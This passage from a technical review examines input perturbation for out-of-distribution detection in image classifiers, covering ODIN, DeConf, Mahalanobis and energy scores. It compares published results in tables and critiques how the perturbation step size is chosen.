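For the 28-layer Wide ResNet, the tuning sets led to six different step sizes, so sorting the transfer results by step size gives a rough curve for each OOD set. All columns after MSP use T = 1000.

| OOD set | MSP | ε = 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 | 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 38.9% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 26.5% |
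| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 45.6% | 32.9% | 25.5% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.5% | 27.9% |
| LSUN (resize) | 35.0% | 25.6% | 18.9% | 17.6% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| iSUN | 40.6% | 28.9% | 21.8% | 21.9% | 21.3% | 21.7% | 22.8% |
| LSUN (crop) | 35.0% | 21.8% | 28.1% | 28.2% | 28.9% | 31.3% | 29.7% |

Temperature scaling helps this network less than it helps the DenseNet, and its contribution is closer to that of the perturbation. On LSUN (resize), temperature scaling lowers FPR95 by 9.4 points, and adding the perturbation at its best step size lowers it by another 8.0.

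A step of 0.0005, about an eighth of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, gives most of the benefit. Results stay roughly flat up to 0.0011 and start to get worse at 0.0014, where the gain over no perturbation on Tiny ImageNet (crop) is only 0.6 points. On LSUN (crop), every step makes results worse, even the smallest by 6.3 points.

### A proof with strong assumptions

In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also proved that, at a high enough temperature, a step within a certain range strictly lowers the detection error, and they called the conditions mild.

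The theorem's assumptions are not very mild. They concern the second-largest logit's average lead over all the logits except the largest, counting its lead over itself as zero. The theorem assumes that this average is above some value λ₁ for every ID input and below a smaller value λ₂ for every OOD input. The two values must also differ by more than 2 ln(N − 1), where N is the number of classes, or about 4.4 for ten classes. If these assumptions held, a threshold on this average between λ₂ and λ₁ would separate ID from OOD inputs perfectly without any perturbation.

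The theorem covers only cases in which the logits already separate the two groups completely. It gives no reason to expect a gain on ordinary data, where the groups overlap, and it is consistent with the harm on LSUN (crop). The 2020 revision drops the theorem and describes its analysis as giving some intuition.

### The best step for each network

The best step size varied a lot. This table gives it in thousandths, so 1.4 means ε = 0.0014. "WRN-28" and "WRN-40" are the Wide ResNets with 28 and 40 layers.

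| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28, CIFAR-10 | WRN-40, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | WRN-28, CIFAR-100 | WRN-40, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| LSUN (resize) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| iSUN | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Uniform noise | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
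| Gaussian noise | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| LSUN (crop) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The last row, LSUN (crop), is the strangest. Every CIFAR-10 network did best there with no step, while all three CIFAR-100 networks did best with the largest steps in the table, close to the 4.0 at which the search stopped. In the first version of the paper, the best value for one of these CIFAR-100 cases was 4.8. The OOD images and the three architectures are the same and only the training data differ, so whether the perturbation helps with a set of OOD images also depends on the training data.

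A large best step doesn't necessarily mean a large gain. The transfer experiment covered only the CIFAR-10 networks, so there is no temperature-only control for measuring the gain on CIFAR-100. Differences in the best step may also matter little. For the 28-layer Wide ResNet above, any step from 0.0005 to 0.0011 gave nearly the same FPR95 on the resized photos.

Liang and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training ("CIFAR-80") and 20 to serve as OOD data ("CIFAR-20"). The DenseNet needed about the same step as when trained on all 100 classes, as one would expect, with a best step of about 0.002 on most of the photo sets. For both Wide ResNets, the best step dropped to 0.0002 on nearly every OOD set, for reasons that are hard to see. For the 28-layer network, that is about a thirteenth of its usual CIFAR-100 value.

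Liang and colleagues used no perturbation (ε = 0) for a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Temperature scaling alone, with T = 1000, lowered FPR95 from 10.3% to 8.7% on notMNIST, a set of printed letters. MSP was already close to perfect on the other four OOD sets, so no method could have improved on it much.

### Closely related classes

CIFAR-20 is a harder test than patches of bedrooms or random noise because its images come from the same collection as the training data. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-80, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 82.4% with MSP to 78.4% and raised AUROC from 76.8% to 78.1%.

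For CIFAR-20, the best temperature was 1 for all three networks. ODIN with T = 1 and ε = 0 is identical to MSP, so the entire 4-point gain over MSP comes from the perturbation.

The best temperature for noise was also 1 on all three CIFAR-80 networks, so the same reasoning applies. With a step of only 0.0002, the 28-layer Wide ResNet's FPR95 fell from 100% to 0.4% on Gaussian noise and from 99.6% to 1.4% on uniform noise. The 40-layer network's fell from 99.7% to 10.7% on Gaussian noise and from 99.7% to 48.6% on uniform noise. If the listed settings are right, the perturbation lowered FPR95 far more on these inputs, which no person would mistake for photographs, than it ever did in the transfer experiment.

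Liang and colleagues give an example of why related classes are difficult. The DenseNet's logits for an apple, a training class, are similar to its logits for a red pepper, which was not in the training classes. In both cases the second and third largest logits are close to the largest, so a detector that uses only the logits has little information to tell the two apart.

Liang and colleagues also tested the DenseNet on the two full CIFAR sets. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%, but AUROC rose only from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the roles reversed, FPR95 barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.4%. They suggest that the first case is easier because the network classifies CIFAR-10 more accurately. These results have no temperature-only control, so they don't show how much of the 9.9-point fall in FPR95 came from the perturbation.

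ODIN also did worse when the OOD images were more like the training images. Liang and colleagues measured this similarity with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two samples that is close to zero when they come from the same distribution. The distance from CIFAR-80 was 0.057 to CIFAR-20, about 0.1 to the resized photos and at least 0.4 to the cropped ones. The 40-layer Wide ResNet's FPR95 was 51 to 54% on the resized photos and 33 to 34% on the cropped ones.

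### Does the choice of tuning set matter?

Liang and colleagues concluded from the transfer experiment that ODIN is insensitive to the choice of tuning set. ODIN did beat MSP on every set of photos, whichever set supplied the settings. But the selected temperature was 1000 every time, and temperature scaling comfortably beats MSP without the perturbation, so it could explain this result on its own.

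The conclusion is too strong when applied to the perturbation. Six of the seven tuning sets led to the same ε, so the DenseNet's results hardly change between them, and the experiment mostly compares identical detectors. The seventh, LSUN (crop), led to ε = 0, which raises FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet (resize) from 7.5% to 14.9%.

The Wide ResNet is a better test because its step sizes differ between tuning sets. On LSUN (crop), ODIN's FPR95 is 21.8% when tuned on that dataset but 31.3% with settings from Tiny ImageNet (resize). MSP gives 35.0%, so tuning on a poorly chosen dataset loses nearly three-quarters of ODIN's advantage.

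The CIFAR-100 results give Liang and colleagues some support. In the 2020 revision, they tuned the DenseNet's perturbation step on iSUN and used it for every OOD set. FPR95 was 18.6% on LSUN (crop) and 57.0% on Tiny ImageNet (resize). In the first version, they tuned the step on each set separately and got 17.3% and 58.2%. The MSP baselines also differ between the two versions, so the comparison is loose, but tuning on a different image set clearly didn't badly hurt detection in these tests.

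Hsu and colleagues later raised the concern that settings tuned on one OOD set might not carry over to others. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that the FPR95 of several newer detectors can vary so much with the tuning set that their ranking changes.

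## Does it help detectors that use other scores?

The perturbation works with any detector score that has a gradient. If S(x) is the score, the step is

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ S(x))

and, as with ODIN, a small step raises the score by about ε‖∇ₓ S(x)‖₁. But a different score has its large gradients at different inputs, so ODIN's results don't settle whether the step helps elsewhere. Researchers have tried it with at least five other kinds of score. It usually helped, and in one case it helped far more than it ever helped ODIN on photographs, apparently for almost the opposite reason.

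Most of these scores have no temperature, which makes the evidence cleaner. The control is simply the same detector with ε = 0.

### A confidence the network learns

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor gave a classifier an extra output c, between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses the mixture c·p + (1 − c)·y instead of the predicted probabilities p, where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A low c therefore reduces the loss from a wrong prediction, but the loss also includes a penalty proportional to −log c. Training pushes c towards 1 except on images that the network would probably get wrong. After training, c is the detector score.

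The step lowers −log c. The network computes c from a real number a as c = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so the gradient of log c is (1 − c)∇ₓa. Since 1 − c is positive, it doesn't affect the signs, and the step is the same as one taken to raise a.

DeVries and Taylor pooled the five photo sets from the ODIN experiments and applied one threshold to all of them. They scored the same trained networks with and without the step, and averaged over five training runs:

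| Training data | Network | FPR95, ε = 0 | FPR95, with step | AUROC, ε = 0 | AUROC, with step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 28.9% | 16.2% | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 23.3% | 18.9% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 19.2% | 11.2% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | DenseNet | 4.2% | 4.2% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 5.3% | 5.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

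For the CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbation removed between a fifth and almost half of the false positives. This is good evidence that perturbation can help without a high temperature, although DeVries and Taylor chose ε using held-out images from the same OOD sets.

The step had almost no effect for the networks trained on SVHN (house numbers), possibly because they made few errors without it. It may also have been unable to remove the errors they did make. About two-thirds of those errors came from LSUN (crop), where the DenseNet's FPR95 without the step was 14.0%, compared with at most 3.1% on the other four sets. LSUN (crop) is also where the step hurt ODIN on CIFAR-10. The results with the step cover only the pooled images, so they don't show whether it reduced the errors on LSUN (crop).

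### A logit in two parts

Hsu and colleagues built Generalized ODIN around a score they call decomposed confidence, or DeConf. It needs a classifier whose logits are quotients:

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

The divisor g(x) lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every class, so it acts like a temperature that the network computes separately for each image. After training, the detector can drop g and use the largest hᵢ(x) as its score, which involves no softmax or temperature.

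There are three versions. Write φ for the features that enter the last layer and wᵢ for the weights the network learns for class i:

- DeConf-I uses the inner product, hᵢ = wᵢ·φ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a learned constant.
- DeConf-E uses minus the squared Euclidean distance, hᵢ = −‖φ − wᵢ‖².
- DeConf-C uses the cosine of the angle between φ and wᵢ, hᵢ = wᵢ·φ / (‖wᵢ‖‖φ‖).

Backpropagation to the pixels starts from the score's gradient with respect to the features φ. For DeConf-I, this gradient is wᵢ, which is the same for every image with the same predicted class. For DeConf-E, it is −2(φ − wᵢ), which points towards wᵢ and shrinks as φ approaches wᵢ. For DeConf-C, its length is sin θ/‖φ‖, where θ is the angle between φ and wᵢ, so it vanishes when φ points in the same direction as wᵢ.

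Hsu and colleagues trained ResNet-34 classifiers and chose one ε for each detector using only in-distribution images. Each cell below gives their AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs, first without the step and then with it.

| OOD set | CIFAR-100, DeConf-I | CIFAR-100, DeConf-E | CIFAR-100, DeConf-C | CIFAR-10, DeConf-I | CIFAR-10, DeConf-E | CIFAR-10, DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
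| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 83.2 → 88.2 | 93.4 → 95.2 | 92.6 → 95.3 | 97.7 → 98.2 | 97.4 → 98.2 | 96.4 → 96.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 76.6 → 84.6 | 95.5 → 97.0 | 91.8 → 95.9 | 96.9 → 98.1 | 96.8 → 98.1 | 95.6 → 96.1 |
| LSUN (crop) | 91.3 → 93.8 | 90.1 → 92.6 | 93.3 → 93.8 | 99.0 → 98.8 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 98.4 → 97.2 |
| LSUN (resize) | 78.4 → 85.9 | 95.5 → 97.0 | 92.0 → 96.1 | 98.2 → 98.9 | 98.1 → 99.0 | 97.6 → 98.0 |
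| iSUN | 76.6 → 84.7 | 95.2 → 96.6 | 91.6 → 95.7 | 98.0 → 98.8 | 97.9 → 98.9 | 97.3 → 97.6 |
| SVHN | 89.6 → 89.2 | 91.5 → 93.8 | 93.6 → 93.2 | 98.3 → 96.8 | 97.5 → 96.1 | 98.6 → 97.8 |
| Uniform noise | 50.4 → 79.3 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 99.6 → 99.9 | 93.5 → 99.6 | 99.2 → 99.9 | 99.6 → 99.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9 → 60.8 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 94.6 → 99.7 | 99.2 → 99.9 | 99.6 → 99.9 |
| Average | 72.3 → 83.3 | 95.1 → 96.5 | 94.2 → 96.2 | 97.0 → 98.6 | 98.1 → 98.6 | 97.9 → 97.8 |

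The step raises the average for five of the six detectors. The biggest gain, 11 points for DeConf-I on CIFAR-100, comes mostly from random noise, which that detector handled worst. Its average on the six image sets still rises from 82.6% to 87.7%.

Perturbation makes five of the six detectors worse at detecting SVHN. For DeConf-C on CIFAR-10, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises by more than half, from 1.4% to 2.2%. The losses look small in AUROC because it is already near 100%. A smaller ε might have avoided some of them, since all eight sets had to share one value.

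In the LSUN (crop) row, the step hurts all three CIFAR-10 detectors and helps all three CIFAR-100 detectors. ODIN's best step sizes for LSUN (crop) showed the same split. These detectors differ from ODIN in score, architecture and how ε is chosen, so the split probably comes from the images and the training data rather than anything specific to the softmax.

Hsu and colleagues also plot how the step affects several scores for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, averaged over the eight OOD sets. The size of the gain depends on the score, and they write that their version of the step consistently improves or maintains performance. This is nearly true of the averages (DeConf-C on CIFAR-10 drops by 0.1 points), but it leaves out the losses on SVHN.

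### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, got much larger gains with a score that ignores the classifier's outputs altogether. They average the features of the training images in each class to get a class mean μ_c. They also compute a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features typically vary around their class means. The score is

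M(x) = −min_c (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. With one feature, the squared distance is the squared deviation from the mean divided by the variance. With many features, a deviation counts more in directions where training images vary little. The gradient of the score with respect to the features is −2Σ⁻¹(φ − μ_c), where c is the nearest class, and the step changes the pixels to bring the features closer to that class's mean.

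The full detector also uses feature ensembling. It computes a Mahalanobis score at several layers of the network and sums the scores using weights that Lee and colleagues fit on held-out ID and OOD images. Each layer has its own gradient and perturbed image, so each adds a backward pass and another forward pass.

Lee and colleagues tested the two additions separately, using a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set:

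| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with ensembling | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Input perturbation alone cuts the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 by 38 points, removing 83% of the false positives. ODIN never gained that much from perturbation on photographs in the temperature-controlled comparisons. The perturbation also takes the Mahalanobis score from much worse than ODIN to better than ODIN.

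After ensembling, the step still removes 58% of the remaining false positives, but that is only 5 points. Ensembling or the step alone achieves most of the combined reduction, so they seem to correct many of the same errors. Someone who already combines several layers should expect the step to reduce false positives by much less than 38 points.

The ablation covers one network and one pair of data sets, with ε tuned on SVHN images. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, ran a broader comparison with an 18-layer ResNet and six pairs of data sets. Turning on both additions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by 10 to 17 points on every pair. Without them, the score was worse than MSP on four of the six. Lee and AlRegib switched the additions on together, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from the perturbation.

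### Going past the mean

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that with the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the step moved the features of SVHN images further than those of CIFAR-10 images. A small step therefore brought the OOD images closer to the class means by more than it did the ID images, which should make detection worse. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Liang and colleagues' explanation, in which ID scores rise more than OOD scores.

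Detection improved because the useful step was larger. As ε grew, the average Mahalanobis distance fell to a minimum and then rose again for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, but it rose much faster for SVHN. At ε = 0.01, CIFAR-10 images were on average still closer to their class means than before the step, while SVHN images were much further away. It is unclear from the formula whether ε is in raw or normalised units.

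For example, suppose a single feature has class mean 0 and variance 1, and an ID image and an OOD image both have a feature value of 2. Suppose also that a step of size ε moves the ID feature towards the mean by 100ε and the OOD feature by 500ε.

| ε | ID feature | ID squared distance | OOD feature | OOD squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.004 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0 | 0 |
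| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 |

At a perturbation size of 0.004, the OOD image lands exactly on the class mean, so it looks fully in-distribution. At 0.01 it overshoots the mean, and the detector can now distinguish the two images.

With many features the same thing happens as long as they change roughly linearly with the pixels. If D is the squared distance, then after the step

D(ε) ≈ D(0) − ε‖∇ₓD‖₁ + kε²

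where k is the squared Mahalanobis length of the change in features per unit of ε. The distance is smallest at ε = ‖∇ₓD‖₁/(2k) and exceeds its original value once ε is more than twice that. Images whose features respond strongly to the pixels have a large k and tend to overshoot early. A logit has no such turning point, because there is no value at which it is "high enough".

Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the measurements with other networks and data sets. The step helped when the OOD features moved sufficiently further than the ID features, but not when the ID features moved further, which is the situation Liang and colleagues describe for ODIN. They tested a modest number of combinations, but the results fit the overshooting account well and are hard to explain with the original one.

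The step also helped two versions of the score that don't use class information. One treats all the training features as a single cloud with one mean. With ensembling, the step raised its AUROC from 98.3% to 99.1%, practically the same gain as for the original score. The other drops the nine directions in which the features vary most, and the step raised its AUROC from 98.0% to 99.1%. A classifier using only the remaining directions got 20.5% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 94.1% using all of them, so the step's benefit here has little to do with confidence in a predicted class.

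### Following one score and thresholding another

Some detectors take the step along the softmax gradient but threshold a different score. The step may not raise that score by ε‖∇ₓ S(x)‖₁, and can even lower it.

The energy score is the usual example. With a temperature, it is

F(x) = T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

The energy is −F. The gradient of F is Σᵢ pᵢ∇ₓfᵢ, the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities. For a confident prediction at T = 1, this is almost the gradient of the top logit. Unlike the log softmax score, F has no upper limit.

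The two scores are related by log S = (f_ŷ − F)/T, where f_ŷ is the top logit. F is never below the top logit, so a step that raises log S narrows the gap between F and the top logit, but it doesn't necessarily raise F. In the earlier three-value example, with T = 1 and ε = 0.01, ODIN's step raises F by 0.024. A step along F's gradient raises it by 0.049, because it increases x₃, while ODIN's step decreases x₃.

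Temperature also matters for F. When T is very large, F is close to a constant plus the mean of all the logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes this mean without changing any class probability, which makes it a strange quantity to threshold. So ODIN's usual T = 1000 isn't a safe default for an energy score.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VMF-GOS*, use this combination in a recent detector for classifiers trained on very unequal class sizes. They train the classifier with synthetic outliers, perturb each test image along ODIN's gradient, and threshold the energy score of the result. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal classes, they compared plain energy scoring with the ODIN procedure, for four ways of training the classifier:

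| Training method | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ODIN procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for class size | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Re-weighting of classes | 67.8% | 73.8% |
| τ-norm (rescaled class weights) | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| VMF-GOS | 70.3% | 77.1% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the last row's gain to their training, which pushes the energies of ID inputs and synthetic outliers apart. They argue that this training amplifies the effect of the perturbation. The table supports this only weakly, because simple re-weighting gains 6.0 points without such training, nearly as much as the 6.8 points for VMF-GOS. The table also has no row for the ODIN procedure at ε = 0, so some or all of the gain could come from a change of temperature.

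The mismatch is greater still in a detector by Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*. They average the absolute outputs of each channel in an early layer and train a one-class support vector machine on the results, which learns a boundary around the training data. The score R measures where an input lies relative to the boundary. The step follows the gradient of the log softmax score, so R changes by roughly

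ε Σₖ (∂R/∂xₖ) sign(∂ log S/∂xₖ)

and each term of this sum can be positive or negative.

The perturbation still helped a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, lowering FPR95 from 25.6% to 15.9% on Tiny ImageNet and from 10.7% to 8.4% on iSUN. On SVHN, FPR95 stayed at exactly 8.46%, presumably because tuning set ε to 0. For a ResNet, FPR95 fell from 7.9% to 5.5% on Tiny ImageNet and hardly changed on LSUN, where it was already 2.5%.

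The gain was bigger on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's FPR95 was 50.7% with VGG-16 and 44.1% with the ResNet. The early-layer detector's FPR95 was slightly higher than ODIN's without the step, but fell to 21.9% and 13.7% with it. Abdelzad and colleagues suggest that the step increases feature values for ID inputs, but they don't test this. The softmax gradient may simply disturb early features differently in ID and OOD inputs. Since they tuned ε on a sample of the OOD data, the tuning could have found a step size that makes this difference useful.

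### Where is there room for gain?

Input perturbation helps most where the score alone does badly. DeConf-I on CIFAR-100, the single-layer Mahalanobis score and the early-layer detector on CIFAR-100 all made many errors without it and improved a lot when it was added. This is partly because a detector with an AUROC of 99% can gain at most one point.

A poor starting score doesn't guarantee that the step will help much, though. Without the step, DeConf-C on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC between 91% and 94% on all six image sets, so it had about equal room to improve on each. With the same ε, the step raised AUROC by 4.1 points on each of the three resized sets and by 0.5 on LSUN (crop), but lowered it by 0.4 on SVHN.

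Whether the step helps seems to depend on whether ID and OOD images respond to it differently in a way the score doesn't already capture. The step adds less when the detector ensembles features from several layers, because those features already provide much of the same information. The shape of the score determines which kind of difference is useful. A score that can rise without limit, like DeConf-I, benefits only when ID images respond more. A score with a peak, like the Mahalanobis score, can also benefit when OOD images respond more, provided the step is long enough to carry them past the peak. DeConf-E also has a peak, but nobody seems to have tested whether it benefits in this way.

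A better score may also make input perturbation unnecessary. In *Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection in Classifier Based on PEDCC-Loss*, Zhu, Zheng and Yan (2022) left it out because of the extra computation. They train the features to point towards fixed, evenly spaced class centres, then score an image in a single forward pass by a weighted sum of two cosines. One measures how close the image's features lie to the space spanned by the centres, and the other measures how close they are to the nearest centre within that space.

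For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, they compared their FPR95 with the published results for DeConf-C with the step:

| OOD set | Zhu and colleagues, no step | DeConf-C, with step |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 26.2% | 6.7% |
| LSUN (crop) | 6.8% | 25.0% |
| LSUN (resize) | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| iSUN | 22.6% | 7.5% |
| SVHN | 17.5% | 23.0% |

DeConf-C does better on the three resized sets, where the step helped it most in the ResNet experiments, and worse on LSUN (crop) and SVHN, where the step had little effect or did slight harm. This pattern suggests that the step may explain the difference, but the two classifiers were also trained differently. Separating the two explanations would require running each detector with and without the step.

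## How is the step size chosen, and what happens when it is wrong?

ODIN's original procedure tunes ε on samples of the same OOD data that the detector must then detect. As Hsu and colleagues point out, it repeats this tuning for each OOD set, so a benchmark with eight OOD sets can have eight step sizes for one network.

Whoever deploys a detector must choose a single ε before knowing what OOD inputs will arrive. They can tune it on other OOD data and hope the result carries over, tune it on ID data alone, or copy a value from a paper or software library.

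### Tuning on one OOD set and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measure how well a detector tuned on one OOD data set works on another. They train a classifier on one data set, tune the detector to separate held-out images of that set from a second data set, and then test it on a third. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, they might tune on handwritten digits and test on random noise. For ODIN, they choose ε and T by a grid search over the range that Liang and colleagues suggested, and fit the threshold on the tuning data. The test uses equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

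They used seven image sets and two kinds of noise, which gave 308 usable combinations of three data sets. For comparison, they also ran the usual evaluation on 46 pairs, tuning and testing on the same OOD set. The clearest failure was a network trained directly to tell the ID images from the tuning images. It was nearly perfect on those two sets but averaged 68% accuracy on a third. In general, the usual evaluation seemed to overrate methods most when they had the most freedom to fit the tuning data. ODIN did better than the other methods on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

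It's hard to know how much of this is due to ε, because the threshold also came from the tuning data. Suppose that every ID image scores above 0.8 and every OOD tuning image scores 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. If the OOD test images score 0.7, the detector accepts all of them and its accuracy is 50%, even though its AUROC is 100% and no choice of ε could have improved the ranking.

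The original transfer experiment is better evidence about ε because it used FPR95, whose threshold depends only on in-distribution images. In that experiment, using a poorly matched tuning set reduced ODIN's advantage over MSP by nearly three-quarters for a Wide ResNet on LSUN (crop).

### Choosing the step from ID images alone

Hsu and colleagues avoid OOD data altogether. They fix T at 1000 and choose the step size like this:

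1. Set aside some ID images that the classifier didn't train on. Their class labels aren't needed.
2. Perturb all of them with ε = 0.0025 and average the resulting detector scores. Do the same for 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08.
3. Keep the ε with the highest average score.
4. Because the list is coarse, this ε may overshoot the true maximum. Halving it guards against that.

In symbols, the choice before halving is

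ε* = argmax_ε Σ S(x̃)

where the sum runs over the held-out ID images. This is cheap, and it gives one step size for all OOD sets. Hsu and colleagues justify it with the observation by Liang and colleagues that ID scores tend to rise more than OOD scores. They argue that a step which raises ID scores a lot should therefore be enough to separate the two groups.

That doesn't follow, because the rule doesn't measure how much OOD scores rise. For a two-class linear classifier, the rule would select the largest ε on the list, even though no step size improves detection.

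For a deep network, the average ID score usually rises at first and then falls as the step gets too long. Suppose that a step of ε raises the average ID score by 1000ε − 50,000ε². The rise is largest at ε = 0.01, where it equals 5. Now take two invented OOD sets:

| | Rise in average score | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | 1000ε − 50,000ε² | 5.0 | 3.75 |
| OOD set A | 500ε − 25,000ε² | 2.5 | 1.88 |
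| OOD set B | 1200ε − 50,000ε² | 7.0 | 4.75 |

The rule gives a step size of 0.01 regardless of which OOD set the detector will be used on. On set A, that step moves the ID images 2.5 ahead of the OOD images on average. On set B, it puts them 2.0 further behind, and the best choice would have been no step.

The list of step sizes doesn't include 0, so the rule always perturbs the images. Adding 0 would hardly help. The perturbation follows the gradient of the score, so a small enough step nearly always raises the average ID score, and 0 would almost never give the highest average. Finding out whether the perturbation hurts detection requires some inputs that stand in for OOD data.

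Halving the step is a sensible precaution. In the example, it keeps three-quarters of the ID gain and cuts the harm on set B from 2.0 to 1.0. But Hsu and colleagues give no test for whether a step has overshot, so halving may shorten a step that was already right.

The rule makes more sense for the Mahalanobis score, which peaks at the class means. Maximising the average score brings ID features as close as possible to their class means. If OOD features move further under the same step, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found, they have overshot the means at that step size. In the earlier one-feature example, the rule would choose ε = 0.02, which puts the ID image exactly on the mean and the OOD image at a squared distance of 64. Real images respond less uniformly, but the chosen step size might still separate the two groups.

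### Is 0.08 a large step?

Hsu and colleagues list step sizes up to 0.08, while Liang and colleagues searched only from 0 to 0.004. The largest values differ by a factor of twenty, but they may not be comparable, because Hsu and colleagues don't state whether their ε applies to raw or normalised pixel values.

If the listed step sizes apply to normalised CIFAR images, dividing them by about four converts them to raw pixel units. They then run from about 0.0006 to 0.02, and the three smallest fall within ODIN's original range. If they apply to raw pixels, only the smallest, 0.0025, falls within that range, and the largest changes each pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale. Anyone who wants to reuse one of these step sizes has to check the code first to see which scale it applies to.

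### What ODIN lost without OOD tuning

Hsu and colleagues compared their version of ODIN with published results for ODIN tuned on each OOD set. All the results are for DenseNets:

| Training data | OOD set | AUROC, OOD-tuned | AUROC, ID-only rule | FPR95, OOD-tuned | FPR95, ID-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 85.2% | 91.1% | 57.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (resize) | 85.5% | 93.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% |
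| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.8% | 85.6% | 29.4% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 98.5% | 90.1% | 7.6% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (resize) | 99.2% | 92.9% | 3.8% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.5% | 89.6% | 13.8% | 51.3% |

The ID-only version does worse on four of the six pairs, and on CIFAR-10 it accepts several times as many OOD images. Giving up OOD data may not explain all of this, because the tuned figures come from the Mahalanobis paper by Lee and colleagues, who trained their own networks. On the other two pairs, the ID-only version beats tuning on the OOD set itself by 6 or 7 points of AUROC. That shouldn't happen unless the networks differ or the original search stopped at too small a step, and such differences could also account for some of the losses.

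FPR95 also varied a lot between training runs. Across the three CIFAR-10 DenseNets that Hsu and colleagues trained, its standard deviation was 16 points on resized Tiny ImageNet and 18 on resized LSUN. The increases of 40.5 and 37.0 points on those sets are larger, so I doubt chance alone explains them.

Comparing ODIN with MSP on the same networks avoids relying on borrowed figures. On CIFAR-100, the ID-only version of ODIN had a higher AUROC than MSP on all six image sets, for both a DenseNet and a ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was lower than MSP's on five of the six sets with the DenseNet and on all six with the ResNet. The ResNet's AUROC fell from 92.0% with MSP to 77.9% with ODIN on LSUN (crop), and from 87.7% to 63.9% on SVHN. The FPR95 results were less discouraging, and ODIN improved on MSP on five of the six sets for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet.

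An overlong step is a plausible cause, since temperature scaling alone improved detection for the CIFAR-10 networks in the original experiments. But Hsu and colleagues tested different networks, and they plot ODIN with and without the step only for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, so the temperature could still be the cause on CIFAR-10.

The same rule hurt other scores much less. On CIFAR-10, the ID-only Mahalanobis detector stayed within 1.1 points of the published AUROC on all three OOD sets, even though it also lost its tuned layer weights. DeConf-C with an ID-only step beat the OOD-tuned ODIN on all six pairs in the table, so a better score more than made up for the missing OOD data.

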